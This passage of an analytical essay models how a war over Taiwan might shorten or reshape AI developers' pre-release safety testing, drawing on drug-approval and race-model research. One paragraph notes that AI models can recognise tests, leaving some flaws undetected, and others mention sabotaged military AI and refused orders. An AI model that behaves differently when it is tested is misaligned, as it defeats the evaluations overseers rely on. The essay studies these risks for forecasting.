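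*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis over a longer period and again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts after approvals made just before a deadline. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that this study also contained errors and omitted obvious alternative explanations. With cleaner data, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli worked at the FDA, which had a reputation to protect, but their objection is serious because a drug with worrying trial results may take longer to review, be approved closer to the deadline and later cause harm, even if nobody hurried.

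The timing of holidays helps with this problem because it is unrelated to how difficult a drug is to assess. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more serious side effects, including deaths, and the pattern was strongest for those that regulators had rushed most. About 20% of approvals came in December, according to NBER's *Exploring the Timing of Reviews and Approvals of New Drugs* (2020), compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly across the year. Regulators might still choose which drugs to finish before a holiday, so this doesn't prove that haste caused the harm, but it weakens the FDA's objection as a full explanation.

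Drug makers finish the main trials before applying to the FDA, so the deadline limits only the time for reviewing the results. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the last steps of the review suffer most, such as deciding what the label should warn about and how to manage known risks. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group similarly had little time to study GPT-4o's test results, although the tests had run as planned. A developer that finishes every test on time can therefore still make a hurried decision. Unlike the advisory group, which can only advise, drug reviewers can refuse a drug or miss a deadline, though doing so does their agency some harm.

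Competition with rivals can also make people hurry. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, measured its effect in structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and compete to publish first. A public database scores how well each published structure fits the experimental data, which gave them an objective measure of quality across thousands of projects. They used facts known before each project began to predict how many citations it would attract. Projects with the highest predicted citations were four percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be in a race than those with the lowest. Scientists finished these projects more than two months faster, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical structure from the high-citation group would be worse than roughly three-quarters of those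 from the low-citation group.

To test whether important proteins are just harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose job was to map many kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less as a project's promise rose. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment that varied how much competition scientists believed they faced. Scientists who expected more competition said they would work faster and make fewer quality checks. The evidence that rivalry lowers quality is therefore stronger here than the evidence on drug deadlines.

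The sizes of the effects imply that only about 7% of the least promising projects and 11% of the most promising ones were in a race, yet quality fell across the promising group. Scientists hurried because a rival might exist. AI developers know even less about their Chinese competitors' progress, so they could hurry without any evidence that a rival is close. Hill and Stein's result also supports starting with a fairly high *c*, since it shows careful professionals cutting back on checks under ordinary career pressure.

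Rushed work is easier to repair in structural biology than in AI. Hill and Stein found that later versions of the same structures eventually recovered most of the lost quality. Improving a structure usually takes a whole new experiment, and replicating a typical one costs about $120,000, so they put the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. But nobody can redo a release after someone has used the model to cause harm. Losing a race also does a scientist fairly little harm. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the same economists found that beaten teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. If scientists cut back on checks for stakes that small, developers who believed that losing to China could decide a war would have much stronger reasons to do the same.

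## How a war over Taiwan would change the trade of testing against speed

The structural biologists who expected rivals gave up some quality to finish sooner, and an AI developer choosing a launch date makes a similar trade. A war would make both delays and faults more harmful, since a late model might leave soldiers without a tool they need and a faulty one might get them killed. How much testing developers still did would depend on which harm grew more.

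### What a testing window reveals

A simple model, invented for illustration, makes the trade exact. A developer tests a new AI model for *t* weeks. With probability *p* the AI has a serious flaw, and the tests miss that flaw with probability e^(−*kt*), where *k* measures how quickly testing finds flaws. Releasing a flawed AI costs the developer *H*, and each week of delay costs it *D*. Its expected cost is

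*pH*e^(−*kt*) + *Dt*

Each week of testing saves less than the one before, because the flaw is less likely to be still there undetected. The developer should stop when the saving, *kpH*e^(−*kt*) a week, has fallen to *D*. Solving for *t* gives the cheapest testing time:

*t*\* = (1/*k*) ln(*kpH*/*D*)

If *kpH* is below *D* from the start, the cheapest choice is not to test. In the table, *p* is 0.2 throughout, and *H* and *D* are in arbitrary units of money. With *k* at 0.5, a week of testing finds about 39% of the remaining flaws.

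| Case | *H* | *D* | *k* | Testing time | Chance of releasing a flawed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.6 weeks | 2% |
| Delay costs twice as much | 1,000 | 20 | 0.5 | 3.2 weeks | 4% |
| Delay costs ten times as much | 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
| Delay and flaws both cost ten times as much | 10,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 4.6 weeks | 2% |
| Someone else pays 90% of the developer's losses | 100 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 20% |
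| Tests find flaws half as fast | 1,000 | 10 | 0.25 | 6.4 weeks | 4% |

A journalist who learns that a company tests for 4.6 weeks can infer roughly how it weighs the harm from flaws against the harm from delay, but not how large either harm is. The company would test for just as long if both harms were ten times greater. A war could change both, so we can't tell from the peacetime testing period whether the company would test for more or less time during a war.

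In the last row, which is the relevant one for a war that cuts off chips, the developer tests for almost two weeks longer than in peacetime but is still twice as likely to release a flawed AI.

If a war multiplies the harm from delay by *d* and the harm from flaws by *h*, every developer shortens its testing by the same number of weeks, (1/*k*) ln(*d*/*h*). If delay becomes four times as harmful relative to flaws, for example, testing shrinks by 2.8 weeks. A company that used to test for ten weeks then tests for 7.2, and one that used to test for three tests for about a day and a half. Both companies cut their testing, so the chance of a cut is the same for the careful company and the hasty one (*a* equals *b* in the earlier notation). Reports of peacetime haste therefore can't help to forecast whether developers would cut testing, only how much would be left.

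The formula assumes that more testing always finds more flaws, but evidence that models can recognise tests makes this doubtful. If half of all serious flaws are of a kind that current tests can't find, *p* in the formula falls to 0.1 and the testing time that minimises the developer's losses falls to 3.2 weeks, while the chance of releasing a flawed AI rises to 12%. A developer that counts only its own losses would therefore test less as its tests got worse. The formula also leaves out the danger that testing itself can pose, as the 2026 breaches showed. *H* covers only the developer's losses, so it includes harm to outsiders only through lawsuits, lost customers and conscience.

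### What rivals add

*D* depends on what other developers are doing, and economists and philosophers have modelled that dependence. The best-known model is in *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility between teams. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

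In the version where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than a rival's win. But with *n* teams, it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), and no team can then do better by changing only its own safety level.

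In this version, hostility and the number of teams affect safety only through their product. With µ at 1, four teams and hostility of 0.5, safety is 0.5 and the race ends in disaster half the time. If a war doubled hostility to 1 and the government merged the four teams into two, safety would still be 0.5, because the smaller number of teams would offset the greater hostility.

What teams know also matters, and wartime secrecy would change that. For two teams and µ at 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

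| Hostility | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Developers today are probably somewhere between the two right-hand columns, since benchmark scores show roughly how good each released model is. If a war hid those scores, developers would move towards the middle column. At moderate hostility that raises the risk, because a leader that can't see how far ahead it is has to assume a rival may be close. At maximum hostility, hiding the scores makes no difference in this example, but secrecy can make a very hostile race safer where capability counts for more than risk-taking.

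The model's main weakness is how it represents harm. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out, a payoff of 0 for everyone means that a disaster hurts all the firms equally. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes instead that only the careless player suffers the setback. Real failures fall between the two. An AI model that helps someone make a weapon mostly harms people outside the race, and a military AI model that an enemy has sabotaged mostly harms the side using it. So a developer in a war has a much stronger selfish reason to test for sabotage than for misuse by strangers. The model also assumes that every pair of teams is equally hostile, whereas in a war OpenAI would presumably prefer a win by Google to a win by a Chinese company.

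Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) models two states, instead of teams, that gradually learn about a risky technology. In each period a state can wait, use a weaker version that it understands well, or use the strongest version it can build, which improves its odds in the race but raises the risk of a disaster for both states. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind has little chance, the laggard waits. When they are very hostile and the laggard is close, it cuts corners, because taking the risk is its only way to win. The shared risk then falls if the laggard catches up.

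A war over Taiwan could easily produce that second situation. Chinese labs trail American ones by only a few months, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. If a chip shortage put the American companies behind, they would have the strongest reason to gamble. But Stafford and colleagues assume that each state can see how much the other knows, and a state at war often can't.

Both models limit hostility so that neither side sees losing the race as worse than a disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) in effect removes this limit by assuming that leaders see coming second as infinitely bad, and finds that rivals race however large the catastrophe is. That conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Whether it applies to a war over Taiwan depends on whether leaders in Washington and Beijing think an AI lead would determine the outcome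 of the war or the balance of power in the century after it.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify racing. It models three labs through a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing labs take 18 months to get through this period, but would take 69 under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. Safety knowledge lowers the danger exponentially with time, as testing does in the formula above. At the racing pace, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. The labs' impatience and the fact that each bears only part of the danger would justify passing up a reduction of only about 0.0075. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for commercial leadership.

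A government that bought from every American lab might weaken the contest among them, and in Gan's model removing that contest closes most of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. But a war would also start a contest with China, and the model doesn't include countries. The model may also overstate the contest's share of the risk. Gan set the strength of the contest so that the model would reproduce the assumed speed, so the effects of anything else that makes labs hurry, such as habit or pride, are counted as part of the contest. The scenario's numbers come from the judgments of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project.

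Experiments on real people are rarer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a two-person race. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which paid more and moved them one and a half steps but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

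Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered the prediction that people would play safer at 90% than at 60%, but the two groups chose Unsafe about equally often. This counts somewhat against the formula, in which a greater loss from failure always leads to more testing. In an unplanned analysis, players whose opponent had just played Unsafe had 80 to 90% higher odds of playing Unsafe themselves. The effect of falling behind was in the expected direction, but the statistical evidence for it was weaker. Volunteers playing for small sums are a loose guide to executives, but a developer that reacts mainly to what it believes its rivals are doing would be easy to rush into cutting tests in a war, when rumours about Chinese progress would be plentiful and hard to check.

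### Seven conditions a war would change

Very little published work covers how developers would test their models during a conflict over Taiwan. Most research on AI and such a conflict is about who would end up with more computing power. The LessWrong post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* describes its estimates as mostly speculation and calls for proper modelling by people who know more. Another forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, adds an invasion to *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, and estimates when each side's leading company would reach a given level of capability. The table is therefore partly inferred from evidence about peacetime, the Iran war and other technologies.

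| Condition | Commercial competition | War over Taiwan | Likely effect on testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | Lost customers and prestige | Lost military advantage as well | Shorter |
| New chips | Supply growing fast | Supply mostly cut off | Fewer releases; less computing power per test |
| Main buyer | Businesses and the public | The state, increasingly | More tests of reliability, fewer of misuse |
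| Liability | Lawsuits by states and individuals | Some protection for military suppliers | Shorter where the state takes over the risk |
| Public record | System cards, evaluators' reports, leaks | Partly classified | Less visible, and probably weaker |
| Insiders | Can object, at some cost | Risk prosecution if they go public | Weaker outside pressure |
| Where models run | Mostly public release | More military and internal use | Release tests cover a smaller share of use |

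### The cost of delay

The strongest reason to expect shorter testing is that delay would be more dangerous in a war, but how much more depends on what the war is about. In Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which players act out an AI race, computing power was the leading motive for China's actions toward Taiwan in about a third of recent games, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Leaders who went to war over chips would care a lot about which side had the better AI. But *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that China might well attack for older reasons, before either government takes advanced AI very seriously. Delay might then be only a little more dangerous than in peacetime, at least at first.

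A short war would put pressure mostly on the models already in testing, because a model three weeks from release could help in a two-month war but one a year from completion could not.

### Chips

Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Infobae's *Taiwán, NVIDIA y el futuro de la IA* (2026). Most AI chips are made with versions of a single TSMC process that probably runs in only two or three plants, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). China could stop the supply without destroying those plants, by deterring shipping. Hanacek and Richards, in *Asymmetric Spending*, point to the Strait of Hormuz, where selective strikes, harassment and insurance problems disrupted shipping without mass sinkings, because owners, insurers and crews decided the voyage was not worth the risk.

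Other factories could not quickly fill the gap. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) expected production to shift to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants outside Taiwan, such as the one in Arizona, delaying the most advanced AI by years. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one estimate that other firms would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and another that output would be depressed for about 15 years. Besides chip plants, AI hardware needs stacked memory, a packaging process in which TSMC is particularly important, and assembly into servers by firms such as Hon Hai and Wistron, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes.

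Companies such as OpenAI and Google would keep the chips they have in a war, so Infobae overstates the loss when it writes that they would be left without hardware to train models. Gan assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months. If it has done so for some years, chips more than two years old provide only a sixteenth of the total. If chips last four years, two years without deliveries would retire only that sixteenth. Unless an enemy attacked the data centres, a war would stop the growth in computing power but leave most of the existing stock.

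However, developers have been able to test models, train new ones and serve customers at the same time because their supply of chips has grown. Without that growth, tests would compete with training and customers for the same chips. Victor Shih, a China specialist at the University of California, expects AI companies to have a "curtailed ability to provide services to customers", according to The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. The armed forces would also want some of those chips. Tests are easy to cut because they seldom bring in revenue.

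Gan's equations give a rough estimate of which effect is larger. If computing power stopped growing at the start of the takeoff period, and labs kept putting the same shares into research and safety, the period would last about 32 months instead of 18. Labs would finish it with about 76% more safety knowledge because they would have more time. If they gave safety research no chips, they would finish with about 12% less safety knowledge than in the 18-month case, despite the extra 14 months, because half of the learning in the model depends on dedicated computing power. This estimate goes beyond what Gan used the model for, and safety research is broader than testing a product. Still, it suggests that a chip shortage helps safety only if developers protect the computing power they devote to it.

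The shortage would also change who is ahead in AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* gives a less certain forecast, because China also relies on Taiwan for much of its computing power, and the United States would stop selling it chips while keeping its own larger stock and the Arizona plant. The size of the American lead matters for testing because developers would have some room to wait if it seemed safe, but would be tempted to release early if it was visibly shrinking.

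### The state as buyer and insurer

A government at war would probably become the AI labs' most important customer, and perhaps take control of them. Whether Washington or Beijing takes full control of its labs depends on how each perceives the risks and on leaps in AI development, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*. A war would immediately affect how each perceives the risks. By the logic of Armstrong and colleagues, a forced merger would reduce the number of teams and could offset some of the effect of the extra hostility, if the merged labs really stopped competing.

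Guaranteed purchases could also reduce a company's losses from delay. A company that knows the Pentagon will buy its model whether it is ready in June or July loses little by waiting, whereas one fighting for market share may permanently lose customers. Operation Warp Speed's guarantees to vaccine makers worked partly this way. But the Pentagon's January strategy favours rapid adoption, so its contracts may reward speed instead.

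The buyer also affects which flaws hurt the company most. In the formula, *H* is a list of separate losses, one for each kind of failure. A military customer raises the losses from sabotage and refused orders but barely changes the loss from public misuse. If the loss from delay grows fivefold, the loss from sabotage grows fifteenfold and the loss from public misuse stays the same, testing for sabotage grows by 2.2 weeks in the illustration and testing for misuse shrinks by 3.2. The company's total testing time falls by only a week, but the public loses most of the protection it got from that testing.

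No published source estimates how legal liability for AI would change in a war, but older law gives some idea. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from certain lawsuits over design faults if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier had warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government didn't. The last condition gives a developer a reason to report what its tests find, but a developer that skips a test may have no known danger to report. It is also unclear whether a court would accept any specification of a trained AI model as reasonably precise.

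The protection would cover military products, but the public version of the same model would still be open to suits like those Florida and California brought against OpenAI. Developers could therefore test the public version more carefully than the military one, or lobby for an immunity that covers both. If Congress granted the broader immunity, developers could end up in the position of the illustration's fifth row, where a developer that bears a tenth of its losses has no financial reason to test at all.

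### Secrecy and the people inside

Secrecy would weaken safety testing as well as hide it. In the race model of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a team that skips precautions moves faster and takes a larger share of the market, but earns nothing if the public finds out. If it moves one and a half times as fast as a careful rival, it takes 60% of the market instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the risk of disaster, skipping them is then more profitable as long as the chance of exposure is below one in six. The chance is probably higher than that for a developer that publishes a system card, works with METR and employs people who talk to newspapers, but probably not for one whose tests are classified.

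*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy even without a war, and the unpublished federal framework for testing AI models is an early case. Secrecy makes cuts to testing more attractive and also removes the evidence of them, so they are harder to forecast. A government could reduce the temptation by having its own inspectors check the tests in secret, as they check other classified work, but it would need many more inspectors than the Pentagon appears to have.

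Insiders would find it harder to speak publicly during a war. The people who told reporters about GPT-4o's tests feared retaliation, and if the tests had been classified, they could also have gone to prison. Some insiders would choose to keep quiet, because a complaint that seems principled in peacetime can look like helping the enemy during a war. Inside the company, though, engineers who think a faulty model might kill American soldiers may push harder for more testing than they would over a chatbot, and a developer that can't easily replace them would have to listen. The available evidence doesn't show which effect would be larger.

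### From public release to internal and military use

Nearly all the reports of hurried testing concern the weeks before a public release. In a war, more of the important use would happen inside the company or on military networks, and the public release date would matter less.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another race model, includes a lag between the capabilities firms have internally and those they have released, and assumes that capabilities generate profit and risk only after that lag. The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but the Hugging Face breach, which came mostly from an unreleased model, is a good reason to doubt it. A war would lengthen the lag, giving a model more time to do damage before anyone runs the pre-launch tests. The safety review that OpenAI requires before internal use would then become more important than its system cards.

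Withholding a model from general release also has a safety benefit that has little to do with testing. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models attackers and defenders who both use AI to find and fix weaknesses in software. When a developer releases a model to everyone, both sides improve and neither gains an advantage, whereas a temporary capability gap in the defenders' favor improves welfare. Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to defenders. A government at war would have its own reasons to want such a gap, so the public might face fewer dangerous models even if developers tested them less. The paper's calibration relies on ratings that a panel of language models produced from benchmark results, so it is better as an argument than as a measurement. It also assumes that defenders can use their head start, but utilities and hospitals patch slowly even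 in peacetime.

### Telling the three predictions apart

The three predictions were that wartime testing would get shorter, that it would stay about the same, and that some tests would grow while others disappeared. An outsider could look for different evidence of each. The cut-offs in the table are judgement calls, set against the recorded testing windows of 7 and 15 days for METR and three working days for the UK institute.

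| What to look for in the first year of a war | If testing gets shorter | If testing stays the same | If some tests grow and others disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators' access to new public models | Usually under 7 days | Usually 7 to 15 days | Under 7 days for civilian evaluators, more for government ones |
| Contents of system cards | Less detail in every section | Little change | More on sabotage and reliability, less on weapons advice and manipulation |
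| Launches that test results postpone | None | One or two a year, as in 2026 | Some for poor reliability, none for misuse |
| Changes to safety frameworks | Lower requirements for all models | None | Exemptions for government versions |
| Hiring and contracts for testers | Falling | Steady | Rising for security, falling for biology |
| Failures after release | More of every kind | No clear change | More public misuse, few failures in military use |

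Newspapers have reported the length of testing more than any other measure, but it is one of the weakest for telling the three predictions apart. The contents of the tests would separate them far better. In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster begins by thinking the predictions equally likely, then learns that outside evaluators' access time has halved. If the chance of that is 80% when testing gets shorter, 20% when it stays the same and 60% when priorities among tests change, the probabilities become 50%, 12% and 38%. Then a system card appears with a much longer section on sabotage and a much shorter one on biology. If the chance of that is 60% when priorities change and 10% otherwise, the probabilities become 17%, 4% and 78%.

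A longer testing window would be ambiguous too. Developers that ran short of chips might release fewer models and test each one for longer, but with less computing power. Comparing the computing power used per test would reveal this, but developers rarely publish that figure. OpenAI's estimate of the computing power its new monitoring needs is the sort of figure that would help, if the company kept publishing it.

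Some of these signs would be easier to observe under classification than others. Launch dates are public, as are most job advertisements and federal contracts, and a jailbreak that works on a public model soon becomes known. System cards and evaluators' reports may stop appearing, but all three predictions are consistent with that, so it wouldn't be evidence for any of them. A war that ended within weeks might include no major release, leaving nothing to check against the table.

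A crisis short of war could test part of the argument before any war began. Hanacek and Richards think a campaign of harassment could lead insurers to stop covering ships to Taiwan. If that lasted a few months, American developers would lose new chips without gaining a wartime customer, legal protection or classified tests. The amount of computing power they then moved from safety tests to training and customers would show how much of the danger comes from the chip shortage alone. If they moved little or none, a forecaster should worry more about rivalry and secrecy. The comparison requires a record of how much testing developers did before the crisis, and METR has been publishing fewer dated reports.
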